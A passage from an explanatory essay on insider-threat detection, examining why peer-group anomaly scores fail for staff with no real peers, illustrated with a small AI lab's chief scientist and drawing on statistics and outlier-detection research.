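The smaller the company, the further down the ranking the software has to go to find peers. Weston and colleagues had thousands of accounts to choose from, and they sorted them by number of transactions before looking for neighbors because quiet accounts are unlikely to follow the same pattern as busy ones. A busy cardholder in that pool had other busy cardholders to match, but nobody else at the example lab opens close to 40 outside documents a day.

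Real labs can be this small. Discovery Loop had 43 people on December 2, 2026, so a list of 20 peers would include almost half of anyone's colleagues. Weston's procedure also used three months of history to find neighbors, which is about as long as Discovery Loop had existed. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had hired over 50 people by late August 2026. They work in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so working hours and location divide the possible peers further. Such companies are no longer rare. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, citing The Economist, reported in October 2026 that researchers and investors had founded 29 independent labs in two years, with $23 billion in funding between them.

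### The reference class problem

Philosophers have long known a general version of this difficulty as the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) cites John Venn in 1866 and Hans Reichenbach in 1949, and adapts its definition from a 2007 article by Alan Hájek. The problem arises when a person belongs to two groups, neither of which contains the other, and the event in question is more common in one of them. Data can supply a rate for each group, but the individual's probability depends on which group someone picks.

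Roth and Tolbert retell an example about a rodeo where 99% of the crowd failed to pay. One spectator, Alfred, is both a former boy scout and a Canadian. Only 10% of the former boy scouts and a third of the Canadians failed to pay. Nobody else in the crowd belongs to both groups, so the narrowest group that fits Alfred contains only him.

The chief scientist is in the same position. Suppose the chief scientist opens the lab's financial forecast. None of the 30 researchers has ever done so, but three of the four other people on the leadership list open it every week. The access is unprecedented compared with the researchers but routine compared with the leadership, and an analyst can't tell from the logs which comparison is right.

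Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group with reliable data. This works well for an ordinary researcher. If the researcher's project team opens 6 outside documents a day and researchers overall open 5, the choice of group hardly matters. But the chief scientist's narrowest group has one member, and the next narrowest groups give conflicting baselines. Sharp differences between the baselines of reasonable groups are a useful warning that a person may have no peers, and a company can check for these differences without choosing a cutoff for Q.

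Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions made across many cases. Suppose the lab has two models of how likely each person is to open a finance file tomorrow, one based on job titles and the other on project lists. If the models often disagree widely, the lab can group the cases on which they disagree and look up what those people actually did. At least one model must be wrong about the group on average, and the lab can correct it and repeat the process until the two models rarely disagree. If the models are fairly accurate to begin with, Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 data points are enough to bring them within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence.

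That is a small number for an insurer or a hospital chain. With one prediction per person per working day, the example lab produces about 15,000 a year and would need more than two years to reach it. The guarantee also leaves out 5% of cases, and the founder, the chief scientist and the infrastructure lead are exactly 5% of the staff, so the two models could meet the standard while disagreeing about all three of them every day. In Roth and Tolbert's account, more data reduces the problem across a population but cannot remove it for a single person.

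### Most employees do have peers

People who work with behavior analytics tend to be less worried, and for most staff they are probably right. In Dark Reading's *How to Get the Most Out of UEBA*, David Swift of the security company Netenrich acknowledges that many anomalies found by comparing peers are "snowflakes", but he finds that even with groups as simple as title and department, "most fall within the norms". Swift gives no percentage, but the example lab fits his description, since at least 56 of its 60 people would have reasonable peers. However, the other four include the three people with the widest access.

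Mike Parkin of Vulcan Cyber, another security company, told Dark Reading that the method suits people with consistent habits, such as call-center staff who work fixed hours in fixed places. Salespeople who travel to customers are much harder to predict. A company may employ hundreds of them, so the number of people in a role is a poor guide to whether they behave alike.

Doron Hendler, co-founder of the security company RevealSecurity, goes too far when he argues that people do not have average behaviors, which would leave everyone more or less without peers. In the card experiment, comparing accounts within groups of similar ones exposed frauds that did not stand out from the whole population. That could not have happened if the accounts had nothing predictable in common.

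Of 1,000 events logged in a founder's day, perhaps 950 are emails, calendar entries, chat messages and documents that half the company also opens, so comparison with other staff works for them. For example, 200 failed logins in a day would be strange for anybody, and on the founder's account they would suggest that an outsider is guessing the password. The remaining 50 events might include board papers, salary files and unrestricted sessions with an unreleased model. A dishonest founder could do the most harm with these, and nobody else's record shows what a normal number of them would be. If each one raised an alert, the founder alone would generate more than twice the lab's budget of 20 alerts a day.

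## What happens to the score when the group is very small

The chief scientist's peer score against the example lab's 30 researchers is about 11.7 on an ordinary day with 40 outside documents, so reviewers get an alert every day.

Compared with the researchers, the chief scientist raises an alert on every honest day. To stop these alerts, someone might compare the chief scientist with the other leaders instead. Suppose the chief scientist opens 40 outside documents in a day, the founder opens 12 and the infrastructure lead opens 8. The three counts average 20, with a standard deviation of 17.4, so the chief scientist's score falls to 20 / 17.4, or 1.15, which is too low to raise an alert. But if the chief scientist opened 4,000 documents one day to copy them for a competitor, the score would still be 1.15, and the theft would raise no alert.

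### Why the score has a ceiling

The score barely moves because the software counts the chief scientist as a member of the group. Each extra document raises the chief scientist's count, but it also raises the group's average and standard deviation, and the software divides by the standard deviation to get the score.

To find the limit, take a group of n people, including the person being scored, and suppose the others all open the same number of documents, x. Write the person's count as x + ny, where y can be any positive number. The group's average is then x + y. Each of the other n − 1 people is y below the average, and the person is (n − 1)y above it. The squared gaps add up to (n − 1)y² + (n − 1)²y², or n(n − 1)y². The sample standard deviation divides this total by n − 1 and takes the square root, which gives y√n. The score is therefore:

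highest possible score = (n − 1)y / (y√n) = (n − 1) / √n

The y cancels out, so the size of the theft does not affect the score. Real colleagues open different numbers of documents, but those differences only increase the standard deviation and lower the person's score.

The highest possible score, (n − 1)/√n, is 1.15 in a group of three, 2.85 in a group of ten and 3.02 in a group of eleven. A three-sigma rule, which flags anyone more than three standard deviations from the average, can never raise an alert in a group of ten or fewer. The lab's threshold of four needs a group of at least 18. If the software divides by n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation, the highest possible score is √(n − 1), which is exactly 3 in a group of ten. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, trace the formula to a 1988 paper by Shiffler and conclude that ordinary z-scores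 are unsatisfactory for labeling outliers, especially in small data sets.

The ceiling is easy to miss in practice. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, describe data on more than 600,000 disk drives in backup servers made by their employer, EMC. The servers kept their disks in groups of 14, and the analysts looked for failing disks by scoring how busy each one was against its own group. No score was higher than 3.474. The team that supplied the data thought the cause was physical, but 3.474 is 13/√14, the highest score possible in a group of 14.

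One solution is to lower the threshold for small groups. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, does this for eight measurements of a uranium isotope. Seven lie between 199 and 203, and the eighth is 245.57. The eighth scores 2.47, almost the highest score possible in a group of eight, so a three-sigma rule would not flag it. Grubbs' test flags it because the threshold for eight values is 2.03.

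For a group of three, the same test sets the threshold at 1.153. The chief scientist scores 1.147 on the ordinary day and 1.155 on the day of the theft, so the test separates the two days, but only in the third decimal place.

### Leaving the person out

Weston and colleagues' procedure avoids the ceiling by comparing each account only with other accounts. The score can then rise without limit because the group excludes the person's own count. A company buying behavior analytics should ask the vendor which calculation the software uses.

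A very small group still causes trouble because a few people give a poor estimate of what is normal. Statisticians allow for this with a prediction interval, a range that should contain a stated share of new observations. Suppose the counts follow a bell curve with variance σ², and the software compares a new person with k peers. The new person's count varies around the true average with variance σ². The peers' average is an estimate of the true average, with variance σ²/k. The difference between the new person's count and the peers' average therefore has variance σ²(1 + 1/k).

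The standard deviation is also an estimate. Two people who happen to open nearly the same number of documents will make it look tiny. Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with wider tails than the normal curve, corrects for this. For a 99% interval, the person's count must differ from the peers' average by at least this many of their standard deviations:

required score = t × √(1 + 1/k)

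Here t is the value that cuts off the outer 1% of the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom (half at each end). With two peers, t is 63.7 and the square root is 1.22, so the required score is about 78. With one peer there is no standard deviation, so the calculation is impossible.

The table compares the two ways of scoring. Its last column shows how often a three-sigma rule would wrongly flag someone who resembles their peers if the software leaves that person out of the peer group and doesn't correct for group size.

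| Number of peers | Highest possible score with the person included | Score required by a 99% interval with the person left out | Days on which a three-sigma rule flags a typical member as too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 78 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 11.5 | 6% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 5.0 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.02 | 3.4 | 0.9% |
| 30 | 5.39 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 9.95 | 2.6 | 0.2% |

The penalty for small size is severe below five members and mostly gone by ten. If the chief scientist's two peers open 8 and 12 documents, their average is 10 and their standard deviation is 2.8, so the interval extends to about 230 documents. If they open 10 and 11, it extends only to about 66, and if they open 8 and 20, it extends to about 675. None of these limits depends on anything the chief scientist did. An ordinary day of 40 documents falls within all three, but copying 600 would also fall within the widest.

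### Masking

The theft of 4,000 documents is hard to detect because it is an outlier (a value far from the rest of its group) that distorts the baseline used to detect it. One person's unusual activity can also make another's harder to detect.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example with ten numbers. Eight lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. Those two are obvious outliers, but they score only 1.87 and 1.91 because they raise both the average and the standard deviation.

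Chamness and Traylor extend the ceiling to cover this. If j members of a group of n are equally far from the rest, none of them can score more than:

√[(n − 1)(n − j) / (nj)]

When j = 1, this is the earlier formula. With two equally slow disks among 14, the highest possible score falls from 3.47 to 2.36. The servers can survive losing two disks in a group but not three, so a method that misses pairs of slow disks is dangerous.

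Masking can also occur in larger groups. If the software adds the chief scientist to the 30 researchers and counts all 31 people, the chief scientist scores 4.9 instead of 11.7, which is still above the lab's threshold of four. If it adds the founder as well, and the founder also opens 40 documents while preparing for a board meeting, both score 3.6 and neither raises an alert. They do not have to be working together for this to happen. By Chamness and Traylor's formula, a four-sigma rule needs a group of at least 86 to catch five equally extreme people, more than the whole lab. (Their paper gives 55 for this case, but a group of that size has a ceiling of only 3.1.)

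Weston and colleagues dropped the quarter of peers that had strayed furthest from their own groups. Applying that rule to the 30 researchers, the founder and the chief scientist would remove eight people, including both leaders. The researchers would then have a clean baseline, and the chief scientist's score would go back above 11.

The rule also drops the six least typical researchers, and the remaining 24 are so alike that their standard deviation is about 2 instead of 3. A researcher who opens 13 documents would then score 4 instead of 2.7. This matters less in Weston's procedure, which has no fixed threshold, than in a product that has one. In the group of three, dropping either of the chief scientist's peers leaves only one, which is too few to calculate a standard deviation.

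Weston and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem, swamping, in which unusual members make an ordinary one look strange. Suppose the founder opens 38 documents, the chief scientist opens 40 and the infrastructure lead opens the usual 8. Although the infrastructure lead's behavior is ordinary, it scores 22 standard deviations below the average of the other two.

Another remedy replaces the average and standard deviation with measures that a few extreme values cannot move far. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a modified score:

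modified score = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation. The analyst measures each value's distance from the median, then takes the median of those distances. The constant 0.6745 makes the result comparable with an ordinary score when the data follow a bell curve. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging anything above 3.5. In their list of ten numbers, the two outliers now score about 26 each.

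In a group of three leaders, one person's modified score can change sharply because someone else's activity changed. Suppose the founder opens 12 documents, the infrastructure lead 8, and the chief scientist 40. The median is 12 and the MAD is 4, so the chief scientist scores 4.7, which triggers an alert. If the founder opens 20 instead and the other two counts stay the same, the median is 20 and the MAD is 12, so the chief scientist scores 1.1 and there is no alert.

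The next table collects the ordinary scores for the chief scientist's normal day of 40 documents, with an alert threshold of four.

| Who is in the comparison | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 researchers, chief scientist left out | 11.7 | Yes |
| 30 researchers and the chief scientist | 4.9 | Yes |
| 30 researchers, the chief scientist and a founder who also opens 40 | 3.6 | No |
| Founder (12) and infrastructure lead (8), chief scientist left out | 10.6 | Yes, though a 99% interval would require 78 |
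| The same three leaders, all counted | 1.15 | No, whatever the count |

An investigator who saw only one of these scores could reasonably conclude that the chief scientist was either a serious risk or entirely typical.

### Do small groups raise more alerts?

Lin states that small peer groups are likely to trigger alerts more often than large ones, because a larger group usually provides context that explains behavior that looks odd in a small one. Lin gives no measurements, but the reasoning holds for first-time events. If each peer has a 5% chance of having used a certain server, the chance that none of 3 peers has used it is 86%, so a person who logs in to it will probably look unusual. With 30 peers, the chance that none has used it falls to 21%.

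It also holds for counts if the software leaves the person out of the peer group and uses the same threshold for every group. As the first table shows, someone with two peers who works just as they do would exceed a three-sigma limit on 12% of days, about 40 times as often as someone with 30 peers.

If the software includes the person when it calculates the group's mean and standard deviation, a small group produces too few alerts, and a group of ten or fewer never raises a three-sigma alert. If it uses a prediction interval, the false positive rate is the same at every group size, but the software misses more misuse when the group is smaller. So a small group can produce too many alerts, too few or none, depending on how the software calculates the score, which the customer may never see.

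For peerless users, whose legitimate activity no available group predicts, the group's size matters much less than how poorly it matches the user. The chief scientist raises an alert every day when compared with 30 people, a large group by the lab's standards. With a threshold of four, that makes 250 false alarms a year, while chance would produce about two a year among the 30 researchers combined if their counts follow a bell curve.

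*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a study of false alerts in surveillance systems, reports a similar pattern across demographic groups. The pattern depended on each group's exposure, roughly the rate at which its members' innocent activity counts toward an alert. At a threshold of five, the groups' shares of false alerts were close to their shares of the population. At eight, the group with the highest exposure made up 2% of the population and 17% of the false alerts, while the group with the lowest exposure, though more than twice as large, produced almost none. Raising the threshold at the example lab would likewise remove the researchers' few false alarms first and the chief scientist's last.

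### Partial pooling

Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, is a standard statistical method for groups with little data. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, describe it as a compromise between complete pooling, which gives every group the same average, and no pooling, which estimates each group separately from its own data. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate toward the overall average, and moves it further when the group's own data are less certain.

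Gelman and Hill's *Multilevel linear models* illustrates partial pooling with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses across 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average, but only two of its houses had been measured. Small groups often have extreme averages simply because they are small, and partial pooling corrects for this. In the radon data, a county's own measurements began to count for more than the state average once about five houses had been measured.

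For a peer group, the estimate is:

estimate = w × (group average) + (1 − w) × (company average), where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of people in the group, σ² is the variance among people in the same role, and τ² is the variance among the averages of different roles. When the group is large, w is close to 1 and the result stays close to the group's own average. If roles differ greatly, τ² is large and w is also closer to 1, because the company average is then a poor guide to any one role.

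Suppose the variance within each role at the example lab is 9, as it is for the researchers, and the variance between role averages is 3. The company average is about 5 documents a day, and a new three-person data team averages 9. The team's own average gets a weight of 3 / (3 + 9/3), or 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7. This is a sensible first guess for a team the lab knows little about. The average for the 30 researchers gets a weight of 0.91, so their estimate would hardly change.

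The chief scientist's role has no other members, so n = 0, the weight is zero, and the estimate is the company average of 5. The variance for a person in an unknown role is 9 + 3 = 12, a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the chief scientist's ordinary 40 documents score 10.1. Partial pooling makes a valid calculation possible, but the chief scientist still raises an alert every day.

If the lab treated each of the chief scientist's past days as an observation of the role, the weight would approach 1 within a few months and the estimate would approach 40. But the baseline would then be the chief scientist's own history, with no information from peers.

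Whether pooling improves the estimate for a particular group depends on how far that group really is from the center. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, give the exact condition for a fixed center. Pooling reduces the expected squared error only if:

(center − group's true average)² < v × (1 + w) / (1 − w)

Here v is the variance of the group's own average. For the data team, v is 9/3 = 3 and w is 0.5, so the right-hand side is 9. Pooling therefore helps if the team's true average is within 3 documents of the company's. For a single day's count from the chief scientist, v is 9 and w is 0.25, so the right-hand side is 15. The left-hand side is 35², or 1,225, so pooling is a bad policy for this role even though it is good on average across roles. Fairall and Glinnan point out this possibility.

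Evidence from security logs is limited. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2022) studied 7,504 users at a large company over 27 days, counting the different destinations each person logged in to every hour. A model with one rate for everyone flagged 1.10% of the test observations. Letting the rate vary by hour and weekday, still without peer groups, cut this to 0.70%. Adding peer groups and login type lowered it to 0.57% with the best grouping, and partially pooling the login-type effect did not change that figure.

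The alert rate depended more on the time of day and week than on peers, and pooling barely changed it. This is unsurprising, since the users were split into 3 to 15 groups averaging at least 500 people each, and the researchers had removed anyone with fewer than ten observations. Without a record of real attacks, they also could not tell whether the missing alerts would have been false alarms or detected real intrusions. They caution that poor grouping can harm the results.

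Gelman and colleagues note that a model can pull each group toward a prediction based on its characteristics instead of toward one overall average. This might suit the chief scientist better. The lab could include seniority, or the number of projects a person oversees, and predict that someone who follows every project will read far more than someone who follows one. But the model needs data from several people at different levels to estimate how quickly reading rises with responsibility. Nearly everyone at the example lab works on one or two projects, and only the chief scientist follows them all.

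## Unusual activity and wrongful activity

Partial pooling and similar corrections give a sounder measure of how far the chief scientist is from everyone else. Whether that distance has anything to do with misuse is a separate question. The argument that it does not, for a peerless user, has four steps:

1. A peer score measures how far a person's activity lies from what the chosen peers do.
2. That distance is evidence of misuse only if an honest person in the same position would act much like those peers.
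3. An honest peerless user does not act like any available peers.
4. So a peerless user's high score is not evidence of misuse, and a low score is not evidence of innocence.

Criminal courts have also had to distinguish unusual events from wrongful ones. In a typical murder case, everyone accepts that a killing took place and the dispute is over who did it. When an unusual run of deaths leads a hospital to suspect a nurse, investigators also have to ask whether anyone killed the patients, as Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) discusses Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who was arrested in 2001, sentenced to life in prison, and declared innocent by the courts in 2010. Similarly, the logs behind an insider alert usually identify the account, but the reviewer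 still has to find out whether any misuse happened.

### What an alert is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an alert should change a reviewer's mind:

chance of misuse after an alert = (d × m) / (d × m + f × (1 − m))

Here m is the share of days that involve misuse, d is the chance that a day with misuse raises an alert, and f is the chance that a day without misuse raises one. Suppose m is 1 in 1,000 and d is 90%.

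Suppose that 1% of an ordinary researcher's honest days raise an alert. Out of 100,000 days, 100 involve misuse, and 90 of those raise an alert, along with 999 of the 99,900 honest days. The chance that an alert indicates misuse is therefore 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%, which is still low but 83 times the chance before the alert.

The chief scientist triggers an alert on 90% of honest days. Over 100,000 days, there are again 90 true alerts, but now 89,910 false ones. The chance of misuse after an alert is 90 in 90,000, or 0.1%, the same as before the alert.

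An alert multiplies the odds of misuse by d/f, the likelihood ratio, which is 90 for the researcher and 1 for the chief scientist. This ratio does not depend on how common misuse is. One day in 1,000 is a high rate of misuse, about 15 days a year across the example lab. If there were only one day of misuse a year, an alert on a researcher would mean a 0.6% chance of misuse, and an alert on the chief scientist would still leave the odds unchanged.

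In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. In the example, catching every case of misuse instead of 90% would raise the chance that an alert on a researcher reflects misuse only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of honest days would raise it to 47%. The chief scientist's false alarm rate comes from the job, so better software can do little to reduce it as long as the baseline is the researchers' behavior.

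For the chief scientist, a day without an alert is just as uninformative. After a quiet day, the chance of misuse falls to about 1 in 10,000 for a researcher but stays at 1 in 1,000 for the chief scientist. A quiet day could even be more suspicious than an alert, because a dishonest chief scientist might copy a few very large files instead of reading across the lab, and so open only about as many documents as a researcher. If only 60% of the chief scientist's misuse days raised an alert, compared with 90% of honest days, the chance of misuse would be 0.07% after an alert and 0.4% after a quiet day.

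### Can a better score remove the peers?

A vendor might reject the first step by arguing that a well-designed score measures how strange the activity itself is. *SetAD* (2025), an anomaly detector that scores data points in sets, was built partly with this aim. Without a correction, a normal point can get a high score because its set contains hidden anomalies. The detector therefore compares the effect of adding the point to a set with the effect of adding a typical normal point to the same set.

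This removes errors caused by an unlucky choice of set, which is useful at a company where some researchers may be misbehaving. But the detector still needs normal points, and at the example lab these would come mostly from researchers. The corrected score would more accurately measure how far the chief scientist is from a typical researcher.

### Does a high score count against anyone?

One statistical objection to the second step is that, across the whole workforce, people who misuse their access tend to score higher, so a high score should count against anyone, whether or not they resemble their peers.

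An alert is evidence of misuse to a reviewer who knows nothing else. Suppose 57 people at the example lab trigger an alert on 1% of honest days, and the founder, the chief scientist and the infrastructure lead do so on 90%. An alert from an unknown member of staff then means a 1.6% chance of misuse, 16 times the starting rate of 0.1%. Once the reviewer knows who triggered it, the chance is 8.3% for a researcher among the 57 and 0.1% for the chief scientist. The 1.6% is an average of these two very different cases, and about 83% of the false alarms come from three people.

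By default, Purview shows reviewers a pseudonym, which protects staff from prejudice. But if the pseudonym also hides the person's role, reviewers lose the information they need to judge whether the alert means anything.

Judging whether a gap in activity is large enough to be suspicious requires the person's own record. If a chief scientist opens 40 documents on an honest day, opening 400 would probably be suspicious, because that is ten times their usual number. Someone who had only the researchers' figures would know that both counts were far too high for a researcher, but not which one was normal for a chief scientist.

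### Nobody is unique in everything

The third step is the most open to challenge, because even a founder has peers for much of the day's activity. The honest alert rate for many kinds of activity could lie anywhere between the researcher's 1% and the chief scientist's 90%. With the same misuse rate and detection rate as before, the value of an alert falls steadily:

| Honest days that raise an alert | Number by which an alert multiplies the odds of misuse | Chance of misuse after an alert |
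|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 8.3% |
| 5% | 18 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9% |
| 30% | 3 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 1 | 0.1% |

The objection is sound, and it limits the argument to particular activities, such as the founder's outgoing documents. The score still has some value even with a poor match at 30%.

Peer comparison becomes less useful when software combines different activities into one alert. Suppose it checks the founder on ten measures and raises an alert if any one exceeds its limit. On nine of them the founder resembles other staff, with a 1% false alarm rate on each, and on the tenth the rate is 90%. If the measures vary independently, the first nine would raise an alert on about 9% of days when the founder does nothing wrong. Adding the tenth raises this to 91%, so alerts occur almost every day and obscure the useful evidence from the other nine. A company can avoid this by scoring the measures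 separately and dropping the tenth from the founder's peer comparison, though that activity then has no peer check.

### A score as one clue among many

Few security teams treat a peer score as proof, and some designers have built this caution into their software. The detector that Kausar and colleagues describe trains an isolation forest for each role. This algorithm cuts the data at random points and gives high scores to cases that take few cuts to separate from the rest. The score counts only as "weak advice", which can lift a case that is already close to the alert threshold.

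Adding points for an unusual peer score works well if the score is weak evidence that is sometimes right. If the score is equally likely whether or not the activity is wrongful (a likelihood ratio of 1), the points are a fixed penalty. Suppose an alert requires 10 points and an unusual peer score adds 2. If the lab assigns the chief scientist to the researchers' role, the chief scientist will get those 2 points almost every day. Other evidence worth 8 points will then trigger an alert, while a researcher with a normal peer score would need 10.

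The company may reasonably want a lower threshold for the chief scientist, who can open almost everything and could do a great deal of damage. The reason is the scientist's access, so it would be better to set the lower threshold openly than to let it result from a score that reviewers may read as a sign of misconduct.

A person can be unusual in fifteen ways at once without doing anything wrong. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* gives the example of a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system flags people who match any 15 of the 1,000, and an innocent person has a 0.0226% chance of doing that. In a city of a million innocent people, it would flag about 226.

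An innocent person in that example matches five indicators on average. If someone's job doubles that average to ten, the same formula gives an 8% chance of matching 15 or more, about 370 times the chance at an average of five. A modest difference in what a job involves can therefore greatly increase false alarms, even when each coincidental match looks damning.

### Minority status and false flags

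Computer scientists studying fairness reached much the same conclusion about ethnic, religious and other minorities. In *Fair Outlier Detection*, Deepak P and Abraham (2020) observed that a detector has to estimate what mainstream behavior is, and that the mainstream tends to follow the majority. Removing gender or ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem, because income, location and occupation carry much of the same information.

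The local outlier factor (LOF), a popular algorithm, can give different scores to people who are equally unusual. It compares how closely packed the data are around a person with how closely packed they are around that person's nearest neighbors. A score near 1 is ordinary, and a much higher one marks an outlier. Suppose a dataset is 75% men and 25% women, and its distance measure treats people of the same gender as more alike. A man and a woman may be equally unusual by human judgment, but the man will have a tight group of male neighbors. The woman's neighbors will be mixed and further away, so she gets the higher score.

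LOF can also miss people who deserve attention. If designers tune the distance measure only for the largest groups, members of a small group may end up so close together in the data that LOF rates them all as normal.

In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) simulated two groups and changed their relative sizes. As one group shrank, its outlier scores rose and the detector flagged a growing share of its members. They note that because investigators have limited time, too much scrutiny of the minority leaves too little time for the majority. At a lab with 20 reviews a day, each review of the chief scientist's ordinary reading leaves one fewer for cases such as a researcher's strange download. Shekhar and colleagues also require that a flagged person be more likely to be a real case than someone picked at random. The chief scientist's alerts fail that test because the probability of a real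 case is 0.1% both before and after an alert.

The detector FairOD aims to flag the same proportion of each group while keeping the original ranking within it. Equal proportions aren't enough, because a detector could achieve them by flagging people at random. But if the chief scientist forms a group of one, the only possible ranking is of the scientist's own days, which amounts to comparing the person with their own past.

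The moral case for equal flag rates is also weaker when the groups are defined by job. Deepak P and Abraham base it on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not suffer for circumstances they did not choose, such as ethnicity. Founders choose to be founders, and their access may justify more frequent checks. The statistical point still holds, because a flag that comes from being in a minority is no better evidence of wrongdoing when the minority is privileged.

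Later studies have found that the direction of the error depends on the algorithm. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) reports that when one group is much larger, most methods wrongly label most normal members of the smaller group as anomalies. In a more controlled test, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (*Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, 2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 with equal rates of genuine outliers, then deleted up to 80% of one group at random.

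The isolation forest flagged many more honest members of the thinned-out group. So did an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary data and treats whatever it compresses badly as an outlier. LOF flagged the small group less often because that group's genuine outliers masked one another, and it raised more false alarms about people in the large group instead. Ding and colleagues had tuned each algorithm for its best overall performance, so poor settings do not explain the results. They add that natural differences between groups can have the same effect even when the data has no faults.

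Even the smallest of these groups had about 200 members. A user with no peers is an extreme case that the experiments did not cover. Still, the experiments give good reason to distrust low scores as well as high ones when a customer does not know which algorithm produced them.

### Who the worker is and what the worker did

In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) measured how much a detector's score depends on who the worker is rather than what the worker does. The study used the simulated CERT logs, and its main test covered 70 scripted insiders and 79 other employees. Angdembay wrote out each employee's day as text and trained a language model on days from employees with no scripted misuse. The model predicts the text piece by piece, and a day's score is its average prediction error.

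A score can be high because the day is unusual for that worker, because the worker differs from the people in the training data, or because some entries are hard for any model to predict. Angdembay points out that these causes can't be distinguished from the score alone. Each day's text combines a profile, which contains calendar details, the worker's place in the organization and simulated personality traits, with a description of behavior, such as the number of sessions and what the worker did in them. Both parts count toward the score in proportion to their length, so the score partly measures how hard the profile is to predict.

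To see what this does, Angdembay kept the model's predictions unchanged and calculated the score separately from all the text, from the profile alone and from behavior alone. The measure was AUROC, another name for the AUC in the hospital tests. Here it is the share of pairs of one day of misuse and one normal day in which the day of misuse scores higher. For example, an insider with two days of misuse and three normal days has six pairs, so if the day of misuse scores higher in five of them, the AUROC is 0.83.

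The usual test, pooled AUROC, pairs each day of misuse with everyone's normal days. Angdembay also calculated a within-user AUROC, which pairs an insider's days of misuse only with that insider's own normal days and then averages the results across insiders.

| Text that counts toward the score | Pooled AUROC | Within-user AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
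| Behavior only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Within a single person's record, the profile was little better than chance at identifying the days of misuse. Leaving the profile out of the score raised the average from 0.684 to 0.851 and improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders.

The pooled test barely measures this ability, because 99.53% of its pairs compare two different people. Suppose the chief scientist in the example lab misuses access on one of the year's 250 working days and scores higher than everyone else every day. Suppose also that the software cannot tell the bad day from the chief scientist's other 249, so its within-user AUROC is 0.5. The bad day still scores higher than all 14,750 of other people's days, so the pooled AUROC is 0.99. A company that saw only the pooled figure would think its detector was almost perfect.

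Even when only the behavior is scored, the score still depends on the worker's profile. When Angdembay replaced a worker's profile with someone else's and left the behavior unchanged, the probability the trained model gave to each piece of the behavior text fell by about 14% on average. The original model, before training on the logs, showed almost no change. This dependence is not necessarily a fault, because backups should be more probable for a system administrator than for an accountant, and the model can only make that distinction from the profile.

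Explanations of alerts can have the same weakness. Ciocarlie and colleagues hope that AI agents will model each user and role and explain why an event is suspicious. Angdembay examined a narrower kind of explanation, which names patterns of activity inside the model that are stronger on days of misuse. In a smaller dataset with five insiders, changing the comparison group changed many of the patterns it named. The five patterns originally chosen were active on only 14 of 73 days of misuse, all 14 from two people. The reason a reviewer receives for an alert could be plausible but mainly describe how the person differs from the comparison group.

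The evidence is limited because the study used simulated employees with scripted misuse and did not analyze people without peers separately. Its main detector also came from a single training run. Angdembay cautions that better ranking within a person's record does not show that a company would make fewer false accusations, because that would depend on where it set the alert threshold.

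## A person's own past as the baseline

The most common fix for people without peers is to compare them only with a record of their own past activity, called a self-baseline. A company can build one for a founder as easily as for a researcher. Suppose the chief scientist opens an average of 40 outside documents a day, with a standard deviation of 10. An ordinary day, which scored 11.7 against the researchers, now scores about zero. Copying 4,000 documents for a competitor, which raised no alert when the comparison group was the three leaders, now scores 396.

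Some evidence favors comparing people with their own past behavior. Wang and colleagues' web-browsing detector worked best with 70% to 90% of the weight on the person's own past. Angdembay's language model could distinguish a simulated insider's days of misuse from that insider's other days.

### How far back the software looks

A self-baseline usually covers a rolling window, a fixed number of recent days from which the oldest day drops out as each new one enters. Sentinel compiles the window afresh each time it needs it, and Microsoft gives a different length for each kind of check:

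| What Sentinel checks about the user | Days of history |
|---|---|
| First time performing an action, using an app or opening a resource | 180 |
| First connection from a country | 90 |
| First use of a browser, device or internet provider | 30 |
| Action, app, resource or country uncommon for this user | 10 |
| Burst of similar operations | 7 |
| Unusual number of devices added or deleted, or of users added to a group | 5 |

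The length of the window determines what counts as new. With a 180-day window, a founder who opens the audit file every January will appear to open it for the first time each year. With a ten-day window, board papers that arrive once a quarter will count as uncommon every quarter. The checks on countries, browsers and devices avoid this problem, but they are better at detecting someone who has stolen the founder's password than at detecting misuse by the founder.

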